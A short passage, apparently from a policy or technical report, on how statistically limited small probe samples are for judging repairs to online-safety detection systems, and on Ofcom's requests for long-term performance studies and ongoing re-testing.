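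Small live samples do not reliably detect modest improvements. With 96 independent probes before a repair and 96 after, the margin of error on the difference is about 14 points for rates near 50%. A tester could confirm a fall from 50% to 20%, but not a fall from 50% to 45%.

None of these three studies followed a repaired system for months, so there is little direct evidence on how long a repair lasts. In its example questions, Ofcom asks developers for long-term performance studies and would give limited studies of less than six months only one point out of five. Ofcom's *Summary of consultation responses* records that X wanted continuous evaluation on its own service, not just on hypothetical ones, and that Britain's National Crime Agency wanted technology that can adapt as offenders change their methods. An operator can act on both requests by repeating the search whenever it changes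 its model or rules and adding newly reported disguises to the starting texts each time.
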